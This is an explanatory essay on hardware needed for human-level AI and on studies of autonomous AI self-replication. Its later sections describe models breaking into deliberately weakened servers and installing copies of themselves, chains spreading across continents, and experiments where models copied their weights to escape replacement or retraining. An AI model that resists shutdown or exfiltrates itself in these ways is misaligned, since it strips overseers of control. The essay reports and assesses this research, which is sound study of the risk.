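Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090, could run a human-level mind at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as John von Neumann, a much higher bar than a competent adult. But he assumed that engineers had already spent about three years making the software more efficient, so his estimates do not apply to the first human-level system.

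Byrnes took the lower end of Carlsmith's figures and estimated that a human-level mind would need no more than 10¹⁴ operations a second. He thought even this was too high, because engineers who understood the brain's learning method could program it directly, without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes thousands of times as much work. Byrnes guessed that programming the method directly would reduce the operations needed by a factor of about 100, and said he was giving no justification for that number.

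For memory, he estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information. One of his arguments was that learning that much would take 25 years at 100 bits a second, a rate that seemed to him, if anything, too high. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its own memory, so it could go through everything a person knows 100 times a second. People don't seem to do anything like that when they think. Someone may need a hint to recall a drawing from school, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any moment.

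In 2024 Byrnes raised the memory estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for error. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so a 100-gigabyte mind would fit only if software kept the part not in use in the PC's slower memory.

One reader objected that the brain needs its 10¹⁴ synapses for speed, even if they hold little information. A compact store of knowledge takes more work to consult, just as a compressed file takes work to unpack. If the computer has to read about one byte for each operation, it must move 10¹⁴ bytes a second, a hundred times what the card can manage. Byrnes replied that if the brain's many synapses saved it work, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He roughly estimated that it gets about ten times less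 than GPT-3. The reader estimated that the two are roughly even, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Another reader allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, or 68 terabytes in total. In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, even five years after the first demonstration of one. Dividing each requirement by what one RTX 4090 offers shows how far apart the estimates are.

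| Estimate | What one mind needs | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, operations | 10¹⁴ a second | about 1 |
| Byrnes, memory as revised in 2024 | up to 100 gigabytes | up to 5 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 12 |
| Objection about memory speed | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | 100 |
| Carlsmith, top of his main range | 10¹⁷ operations a second | 1,200 |
| One byte per synapse | 68 terabytes | 2,800 |
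| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second | 3,600 |

These counts ignore the fact that many cards work together less well than one large card would, because the connections between cards are much slower than the memory on each. A mind that needs one card could run in someone's home. A small firm could run one that needs twelve, but one that needs thousands would require a data centre. The evidence from the brain does not rule out any of these.

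### A brain in a box, or a data centre

Byrnes's biggest worry about his estimate was that AI researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, and compensate with scale. Many people would say this describes large language models. Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that these models will never reach human level in his demanding sense, and that someone will eventually find a different method that needs very little hardware. He was defending part of an older scenario, "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's unimpressive program becomes superintelligent within months or less.

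His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as more or less one learning method, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it let people invent farming, computers and rockets without modification. Nobody yet knows how it works, so he thinks there is at least one very powerful learning method left to discover. Once it is discovered, he expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train a human-level mind from scratch and run it. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build such a mind.

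The claim about training holds only for a figure below his ceiling of 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that ceiling, 20 years of experience takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which one RTX 4090 would need 24 years to perform. If his guess of a hundredfold reduction is right, the card would need about three months. Without that reduction, a hundred cards working together perfectly could finish in the same time, and a university department could still obtain that many.

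Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. On that view, the first human-level AI will be large, costly and tied to data centres, because companies will have reached it by adding computing power. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* predicts, based on a comparison with the brain, that human-level AI will take roughly as much computation to train as GPT-4 did, and superintelligence far more. Over 30 years, a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations and moves about as many bytes, but graphics chips are 100 to 1,000 times worse at moving data than at arithmetic.

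One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that several quite different language model designs perform about as well as the standard one and none does much better, which suggests that most of the progress has come from scale. Another replied that the designs may share a limit because they share a general approach. A third saw no reason to expect a new method within ten years, given how long neuroscientists have already been looking. But computing power is now cheap enough for many people to experiment. One estimate in the discussion put the cost of a human lifetime's worth of operations at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 within five years.

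So far, events have fitted the data-centre view better. The models that people now debate calling AGI came from large companies with enormous clusters, and no small team has matched them using one graphics card. But this would also be true up to the discovery Byrnes expects, so it's weak evidence against him.

Byrnes argued that AI on home computers would matter even if whoever owns a data centre could always run something more capable. The ability needed to design a pandemic doesn't depend on what the strongest system elsewhere can do, he reasoned, and the owners of the strongest systems might not use them to protect everyone else. One reader wrote that if Byrnes is right about the hardware, AI governance is "completely and resoundingly fucked", and people would have to learn how to make such a system safe before anyone invented it.

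A possibility between the two views is that human-level AI first appears in a data centre and later runs on less hardware. Current language models give some idea of how quickly the hardware requirement could fall.

### What fits on a graphics card

To run quickly, a model has to fit in the graphics card's own memory. The space that its weights take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

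Companies often publish weights at 16 bits each. *Quantisation* means storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller but lowers its quality somewhat. Four bits is a common choice for home use.

The card also has to read the weights from memory each time it produces a token. In a *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token, this sets a rough speed limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

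Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the card can read its memory, about 1,000 gigabytes a second for an RTX 4090.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Speed limit at 4 bits and 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 222 tokens a second |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 74 tokens a second |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 2.7 tokens a second |

At 74 tokens a second, the 27-billion-parameter model writes much faster than anyone can talk. The card spends nearly all of its time reading weights, which takes about 13.5 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond. Each read can serve several conversations at once, so a single card can run several copies of the model with little loss of speed, as long as its memory can hold all the conversations.

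The model with 744 billion parameters, a size typical of the largest open-weight models, is too large for one RTX 4090. Its weights alone would fill sixteen of them. The speed limit in the table is too low for most models of this size, because they are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the card reads 1.5 gigabytes per token, which raises the limit to about 670 tokens a second. The model still takes up about 15 gigabytes of memory, because the next token may require any of its weights.

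Besides the weights, the card has to hold the key-value cache, which stores results the model has already computed from the text so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, allowed 6.6 gibibytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 more for other software. (A gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, and about 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes.

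Long tasks leave less memory for the model's parameters. Models that reason step by step before answering can write 20,000 tokens at a time, which Epoch AI estimates requires a cache of about 15 gibibytes. On an RTX 4090, this would leave space for only about 11 billion parameters, though there are ways to shrink the cache. An agent tracking days of work would run into this limit constantly unless it stored its notes elsewhere and looked them up.

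### How long the best abilities take to reach home computers

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that can run on a home computer with one top gaming card to the best models of any kind. The home models matched the leading models' scores an average of 6 to 12 months later, depending on the test.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
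| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer, scored 74%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size lag behind closed ones by 5 to 22 months. The lag for models that run on home computers is therefore not obviously longer, even though they are much smaller.

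Epoch AI gives several reasons why small models can follow the leaders. Developers of open-weight models have scaled up about as fast as the leading companies, each generation of graphics cards can hold larger models, and developers can use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Distillation requires an existing large model, so it helps explain how small models follow the leaders but gives no reason to think they could reach the same abilities first.

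Models with the same test score may still differ in ability. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, and its figures show how misleading a single test can be. Microsoft's Phi 4, a model with about 15 billion parameters from December 2024, scored 57.5% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Yet people on LM Arena slightly preferred GPT-4. They liked the answers of Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, about as much as those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, but Gemma scored 43% on GPQA-Diamond and Claude scored 60%.

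These tests also consist mostly of short questions with short answers, so they don't measure whether a program could look after itself for days. Small models can store fewer facts, which matters more in work that draws on many subjects than on a test of reasoning. The lag in general ability is therefore probably longer than 6 to 12 months, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Most personal computers have nothing like the RTX 5090, which costs up to $2,500. Such cards are therefore not quite as widespread as Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* may suggest when it describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people.

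Some engineers expect the trend to continue. In a talk, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 graphics card would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, among the largest open-weight models of 2026 (AI Engineer, 2026). He called this prediction conservative. He meant a future, more efficient model, not GLM 5.2 itself compressed to fit on the card.

If a lag of a year or two also applied to human-level AI, a mind that first ran in a data centre would soon have a rough equivalent on gaming PCs. We can't infer from the trend that it would apply, because a model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits, and there must be some limit to how much ability fits into that space. Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes would fit, but his revised 100 gigabytes would not, and 68 terabytes is far too large.

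### Hardware overhang

With a hardware overhang, the chips are already in place when the software arrives, so many copies can start at once. The number depends on how much hardware each copy needs. Suppose the world has a million suitable graphics cards. If a human-level mind arrives early, when the software is so inefficient that each copy needs 3,600 cards, they can run about 280 copies. If it arrives later, when each copy needs only one card, they can run a million. People will probably have bought more cards by then, and ten times as many cards could run ten million copies.

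A late arrival could therefore be more sudden. The hardware for a very large population of AIs would already be in place, whereas if AI arrived early, most people would first hear of an expensive system in one building and would have some time to react while it became cheaper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this to argue for building AGI sooner. He wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less of an overhang.

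Byrnes thinks the argument carries very little weight because he estimates the overhang is already enormous. He expects there are enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level minds running at human speed. That number depends almost entirely on how much hardware he thinks one mind needs. If each mind needed 100 cards' worth, the same chips could run only a few million minds, and if each needed 3,600, they could run fewer than a few hundred thousand.

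Karnofsky estimates that the builder of an early human-level system could run a great many copies of it on the cluster that trained it. The system would have to start as a single copy only if running one copy took the whole cluster.

The chips in an overhang already belong to people and firms, most of whom are using them for something else. A company could buy or rent some of them. A program acting on its own would have to find suitable machines, get access to them and copy its weights to them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes.

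## Whether AI systems can copy themselves without help

To copy itself to someone else's computer, a program has to get the use of that computer, bring its own files along and get them working in an unfamiliar place. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, divides the job into four abilities:

1. Obtaining resources. The system gets the use of a computer that can run it, for example by renting one, along with any money this takes.
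2. Obtaining the weights. It gets a copy of its own weights out of wherever its developer keeps them.
3. Setting up a copy. It installs the weights on the new computer, together with the software that lets them work as an agent.
4. Persisting. The copy keeps running, even if the machine restarts or someone tries to remove it.

How hard it is for an AI system to copy itself without help depends on the system. An open-weight model can download its own weights, whereas Claude would have to get its weights off Anthropic's servers, past the staff who protect them. A small model can also run on many more computers than a large one. Small open-weight models therefore face the fewest obstacles to copying themselves, but they are less capable than the largest closed models and more likely to make mistakes in the attempt.

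Before 2026, researchers either tested hacking and self-copying separately or gave the system a computer to copy itself to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a computer and install a copy of itself that could do the same. According to the paper, nobody had shown this before.

### Each ability by itself

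In April 2025 AISI published *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, which describes a set of tests for the four abilities. Seven models attempted 20 families of tasks in closed-off environments. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts meets it.

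The models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating the website of a company that rents it out. They were much worse at setting up copies and keeping access to a machine. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to put copies of itself on a network of machines, and each copy then had to do the same. AISI concluded that no model could yet perform all the components of replication. It also warned that even a model that passed every test might fail to combine them.

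The warning is reasonable because errors add up over a long job. If copying takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again will do better, but the only way to find out how much better is to test the whole job.

Results also depend on what counts as a copy. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, counts copying a file on the same machine as self-replication, but ranks it below copying to a neighbouring machine. Eight leading models attempted five tasks each and completed 26 of the 40, or 65%. None got beyond level 2 on either of the two scales. The success rate is less alarming than it sounds because some of the completed tasks were as simple as copying a file.

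### Copying to a machine the system can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first widely reported claim that AI systems could copy themselves. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, software that let them operate a computer. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that, in ten trials, the Llama model produced a separate, working copy of itself 50% of the time and the Qwen model 90% of the time. In one scenario, the system had to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself before that happened. In the other, it had to make a copy that would then make another. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often worked around the problem.

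In March 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, reported a larger study in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. Air and colleagues note that one of the 11, which used a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded 70% of the time. At 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a top gaming graphics card.

The researchers gave these systems a computer and the models' weights, so the tests mainly measured whether they could set up a copy. A short script written by a person could do that on a machine prepared in advance, but the models could also deal with problems that nobody had foreseen. This flexibility, which the Morris worm lacked, is the main reason to take the Fudan results seriously. The experiments did not test whether a model could get into a computer whose owner didn't want it there.

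### Breaking into the machine first

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They set up a web server with a planted security weakness and graphics chips powerful enough to run the model. They gave an agent the server's address and told it to break in and install a working copy there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a question from the agent. In most runs, the agent's machine and the target were sealed-off parts of the same physical server.

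The closed models, Claude and GPT, had no access to their own weights, so the team had them install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
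| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models improved in a similar way. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in a combined 132 runs, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced 12 in 36 runs.

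The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months, the study's most quoted result, came almost entirely from models getting better at copying the weights and running them after hacking the server. Claude Opus 4 already took control of the server every time, but it then nearly always failed to move the weights across or get them running, which Opus 4.6 usually managed. AISI calls this ability setting up a copy, and its tests a year earlier had shown this to be one of the models' two weakest abilities. Each model had only 36 runs, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, but these ranges are still far apart.

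When an open-weight model agreed to the task and broke in but still failed, it had usually run out of space for the text it was working with, or a transfer had taken too long. Air and colleagues attribute this more to the set-up than to limits on the models' ability. But a program on its own would face the same problems, and a gaming card leaves it less space for text than the data-centre chips in these tests.

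GPT-5.4 refused the task 46 of 82 times, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times. If refusals count as failures, their success rates drop to 15% and 7%. How often a model refused depended partly on how the team worded the task. People can also remove an open-weight model's safety training by training it further, so refusals would not stop a determined person from using such a model.

The study also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. The team started new runs from servers on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, and aimed the copies at servers with other planted weaknesses. The copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one attempt, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. A copy that could keep trying would be much more likely to succeed, as long as nobody noticed its failures.

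For a more realistic test, the team rented four machines from different companies and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first, in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India, all without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team then stopped it. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The team had prepared every server and arranged for each copy to find the next server.

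Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to fit on a gaming card if compressed. They ran it on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, more than three times what an RTX 4090 has. Small losses of quality from compression matter in a job with many steps, so the compressed model might succeed less than 33% of the time.

### Television boxes

Few home computers have a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but many homes have a cheap internet-connected device that nobody updates. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread across such devices. They concluded that small models might be months away from being able to. They tested parts of the process in separate experiments, which news reports sometimes conflated.

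One experiment tested whether an AI system could set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of machine, including Apple computers, a PC with an RTX 4090 and several kinds of data-centre hardware.

Another experiment measured how well a larger model runs on very weak devices. The researchers spread Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimated that the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new device, and Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours. A conventional worm can do its work in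 seconds on a new machine of the kind its author expected.

The experiment closest to replication used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a control interface that the researchers had left open. An agent started on one device and had to spread to the others, installing a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but didn't do so effectively.

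GLM-5.2 could manage the spread, but it is far too big for a television box or the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundredth as many parameters. Zhou and Freeman found other models that came closer to fitting on the devices, but these could not manage the spread.

They expect the gap to close soon, based on a forecast that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If small models keep improving at their past rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that spread by carrying their own weights might be possible soon after. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, made the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the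 year.

Test scores can overstate what small models can do, so a small model could match GLM-5.2's score on the index by the forecast date without being able to do the same job. Confirming the forecast would require repeating the eight-device test with a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer and no help from a larger one. Memory would still be a constraint, because a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and the boxes in the study had 4 gigabytes each. Running one copy would take several boxes, which would have to stay in contact.

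Zhou and Freeman also calculated how much computing a very large population of such copies could do. The Kimwolf botnet had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B, there would be about 133,000 copies. Together they would do about as much inference as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a small company could rent. Counting copies can therefore make them seem able to do much more work than they could.

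### Installing something else

In two of these studies, the most successful systems installed other models instead of copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, and GLM-5.2 installed a Llama model. Critics of the Anthropic study made this point soon after it appeared. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists their main complaints: the researchers had simplified the experiments, the controlling model ran elsewhere, and the results did not show self-replication.

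The critics are right that self-replication requires a copy that can make further copies. Llama 3.1 8B had not shown that it could do this, so anyone who switched off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. In the Palisade tests, the copies could in principle have continued, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had also passed the test. But after the first step, Claude would have left behind Qwen models, which succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude.

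The clearest evidence of self-replication therefore comes from the Qwen models in the Palisade study. They are weaker than the systems that made headlines and succeeded less often, but they did install their own weights, and some of their copies then did the same.

An agent can also spread without moving any model weights. Much of the difference between two agents using the same model is in a few text files that hold their instructions and notes on past work. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that copying such files is much easier than copying the weights of a leading model, which are very large and which some companies have begun to protect. An agent could copy its files to a rented server and keep using the same company's model over the internet. The company could still stop every copy by refusing to serve them, whereas the worry about widespread hardware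 assumes that there is no such central off switch. The company would lose this control if the copies could work just as well with an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Easy targets and large files

None of the studies tested all four abilities together under realistic conditions. In each one, researchers supplied some of what a system would have to obtain for itself.

| Study | Resources | Weights | Setting up a copy | Persisting |
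|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately |
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied | Tested | Not tested against defenders |
| Air and colleagues | Break-in to a server with a planted weakness | Supplied: the model's own for Qwen, Qwen's for closed models | Tested | Not tested against defenders |
| Zhou and Freeman | Simulated devices left open | Supplied: a smaller model's | Tested | Not tested against defenders |

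Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, objected that Palisade's targets were too easy and that such large transfers would be easy to notice. Air and colleagues largely agree about the targets. Each server had a single, simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally add, and it held login details that real websites rarely expose in that way. They also told the agent where the server was. Outside the laboratory, a program would have to find a machine that was reachable, badly protected and equipped with suitable graphics chips. They did not test this search, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication today.

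How much the easy targets matter depends on how fast AI is getting better at finding weaknesses. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that the main technical bottleneck for worms that destroy data is top-level skill in turning software flaws into working attacks, which is much harder than the rest of the work. On this view, the Palisade study left out the hardest part. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security has since made that much harder, and states have carried out the major attacks of recent years.

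Air and colleagues reply that others already study how well AI can break into computers, and that their own work is about what happens afterward. They point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found and used real weaknesses and escaped a closed-off test environment, though it did not copy its weights. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Weak targets are common outside laboratories, especially among the cheap devices in Anthropic's study. So the objection is a good reason not to read 81% as the chance of success against a well-run company, but a weaker reason to think that replication is impossible.

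O'Reilly's point about transfers is strongest for large models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and someone watching the network could notice a file of that size arriving at a machine that had no use for it. Air and colleagues agree that a model leaves visible traces when it copies itself, but say that companies with suitable machines move large models all the time. Their reply is more convincing for an AI company than for an office. Tom's Hardware adds that a model split across 15 television boxes would produce a huge amount of traffic just by running. Both kinds of traffic will become harder to notice as smaller models become more capable.

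Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned about exaggeration by vendors. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the Qwen, Gemma, GLM and Llama models in its study come from competitors, so it may gain if people see open-weight models as dangerous. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "fearmongering-as-hype". A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the results, but the details that most weaken the headline, such as the separate server and the speed of 0.39 tokens a second, come from Anthropic's own study. Palisade doesn't sell models, though it does campaign about AI risk. It has published its code and the records of its runs, so others can repeat the experiments.

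Jessica Ji, who researches AI and cybersecurity, pointed out that nobody knows how likely this kind of replication is in practice. The likelihood depends partly on how many suitable machines there are, how quickly people would respond and whether anyone would start the process, none of which a laboratory success rate measures. GovAI has tried to estimate the risk from AI-enabled worms by combining its own analysis with a small pilot survey. This may be the best method available, but it relies on opinion.

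The researchers put more weight on the trend than on any one success rate. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet also called the trajectory the part that is "genuinely new". The trend is real, but its steepest part is in installing a model on a machine after an easy break-in. Opus 4.6 has little room left to improve at that, and progress against defended machines could be faster or slower.

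### Able to copy, or inclined to

In all the replication tests above, the researchers told the system to copy itself or gave it a task that included doing so. BGR's main caveat about the first Fudan study was that the models were following instructions. The tests measure capability, meaning whether a system can replicate when someone wants it to. Measuring *propensity*, meaning whether it would try without being told, requires different experiments.

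AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues, even though the success rate it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Other researchers have provoked attempts by putting models in particular situations:

- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that someone was going to replace them.
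- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without the documents.
- Boxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under pressure to keep a service running. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

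In these experiments, the models copied themselves without a direct order, but researchers had designed the situations to bring out such behaviour and had made copying easy. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate. They think that could change as companies train agents to pursue goals over longer periods, since an agent that survives has more time to reach its goal.

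A program can spread without any such motivation, however. In Palisade's chain across three continents, one person typed the instruction once, and each copy passed it to the next along with the weights. The second premise, that the software can copy itself without help, depends little on whether the aim of spreading came from training or from a sentence in a text file. But the source of the aim matters a great deal for the premise about harmful goals, because one malicious or careless person could supply an aim that the model would never have formed.

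### Self-replication in developers' safety policies

Several AI companies publish policies that require them to take certain precautions before going further if a model's dangerous abilities reach a certain level. Self-replication used to be prominent in the policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Air and colleagues trace how it lost that prominence.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which a model could reach without requiring ASL-3. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it entirely from the abilities that trigger ASL-3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once listed it among the tracked abilities that could delay a release. Version 2, from 2025, moved it to a list of research topics, so it no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

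Two arguments support these changes. First, a closed model must get access to its own weights before it can copy them, so securing the weights may do more to prevent copying than limiting the model's ability to install software. Second, the skills needed for replication are mostly those of a competent system administrator, which a company that sells coding agents is trying to improve. If every useful agent crosses the threshold, it would soon stop giving the company useful information.

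The timing still looks odd, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dates from the same year as Claude Opus 4.6, the first Anthropic model to install working copies in most of Palisade's runs. A formal threshold would have required Anthropic to respond to such a result, but now it can decide whether to. Each policy covers only its own company's models, so neither applies to the Qwen models, the only ones in Palisade's tests to install their own weights.

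## How fast copies could spread and whether they could be removed

Copies of a program are a lasting problem only if they multiply faster than people remove them. Zhou and Freeman expect that an AI spreading across cheap household devices might need days to double its number of copies, which is very slow for malware. They still think it would be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off. Past efforts to remove unwanted programs from millions of machines have had mixed results.

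### Copying against removal

Suppose that *K* machines in the world are suitable, meaning that a copy could get into them and run on them, and that *N* of them already hold a copy. Each copy makes new ones at a rate *b* while free machines are plentiful, and people remove copies at a rate *d*. The number of copies then changes at the rate

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

The factor 1 − N/K is the share of suitable machines that are still free. As the copies fill more machines, more of their attempts reach machines that already hold one. Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that people can catch again after recovering.

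If *d* is greater than *b*, the population shrinks until it dies out. If *b* is greater, the population grows until people remove copies as fast as new ones are made. At that point *b*(1 − *N*/*K*) = *d*, so the population settles at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*).

If each copy of a program makes a new one every 3 days, *b* is 1/3 per day. That is about as fast as Zhou and Freeman's 26-billion-parameter model could copy itself on very weak devices, given its set-up time of at least 71 hours. If people remove a copy after 2 days on average, *d* is 1/2 per day and the population shrinks. If they take 10 days, *d* is 1/10 per day, and the population at first doubles about every 3 days, then settles at 70% of the suitable machines.

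| Average time until removal | Copies each one makes before removal, at first | Early change in numbers | Share of suitable machines in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.67 | Halve every 4.2 days | None |
| 4 days | 1.3 | Double every 8.3 days | 25% |
| 10 days | 3.3 | Double every 3.0 days | 70% |
| 30 days | 10 | Double every 2.3 days | 90% |
| 1,000 days | 333 | Double every 2.1 days | 99.7% |

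Cutting the removal time from 4 days to 2 eliminates the copies, but cutting it from 1,000 days to 30 hardly reduces their number. With a million suitable machines and a removal time of 10 days, one copy would become 350,000 in about 58 days. Once the number of copies settled at 700,000, people would be clearing 70,000 machines a day without reducing the total.

The equation leaves out chance, which matters a lot when there are few copies. Someone may find the first copy before it has made another. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the chance that a single copy's line dies out early is d/b, or 30% when removal takes 10 days. If ten copies start separately, the chance that all ten lines die out is about six in a million.

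In the equation, a cleaned machine also becomes suitable again, so another copy can move in. If people repair the weakness whenever they delete a copy, *K* falls with each removal and the population eventually dies out, even if it grew at first. Repairs may also slow the copying, because copies have to search longer for a suitable machine. Suppose the search takes nearly all of the 3 days, and people repair half of the million machines before the program reaches them. Each new copy then takes about 6 days. If removal still takes 10 days, the population settles at 40% of 500,000 machines, which is 200,000 copies instead of 700,000.

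### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

After its hacking experiments, Palisade built a public simulator to show what could happen if AI agents spread as easily in the real world as they had in the laboratory. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulator uses the replication times and success rates from the experiments, lets each copy make others and assumes that they never run out of targets. In one scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours.

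Going from one copy to 13,000 takes about 13.7 doublings, so each took about 53 minutes. At one doubling every 3 days, the same growth would take 41 days. The difference comes mostly from the machines. Palisade's agents had easy targets with powerful chips, while Zhou and Freeman were considering television boxes.

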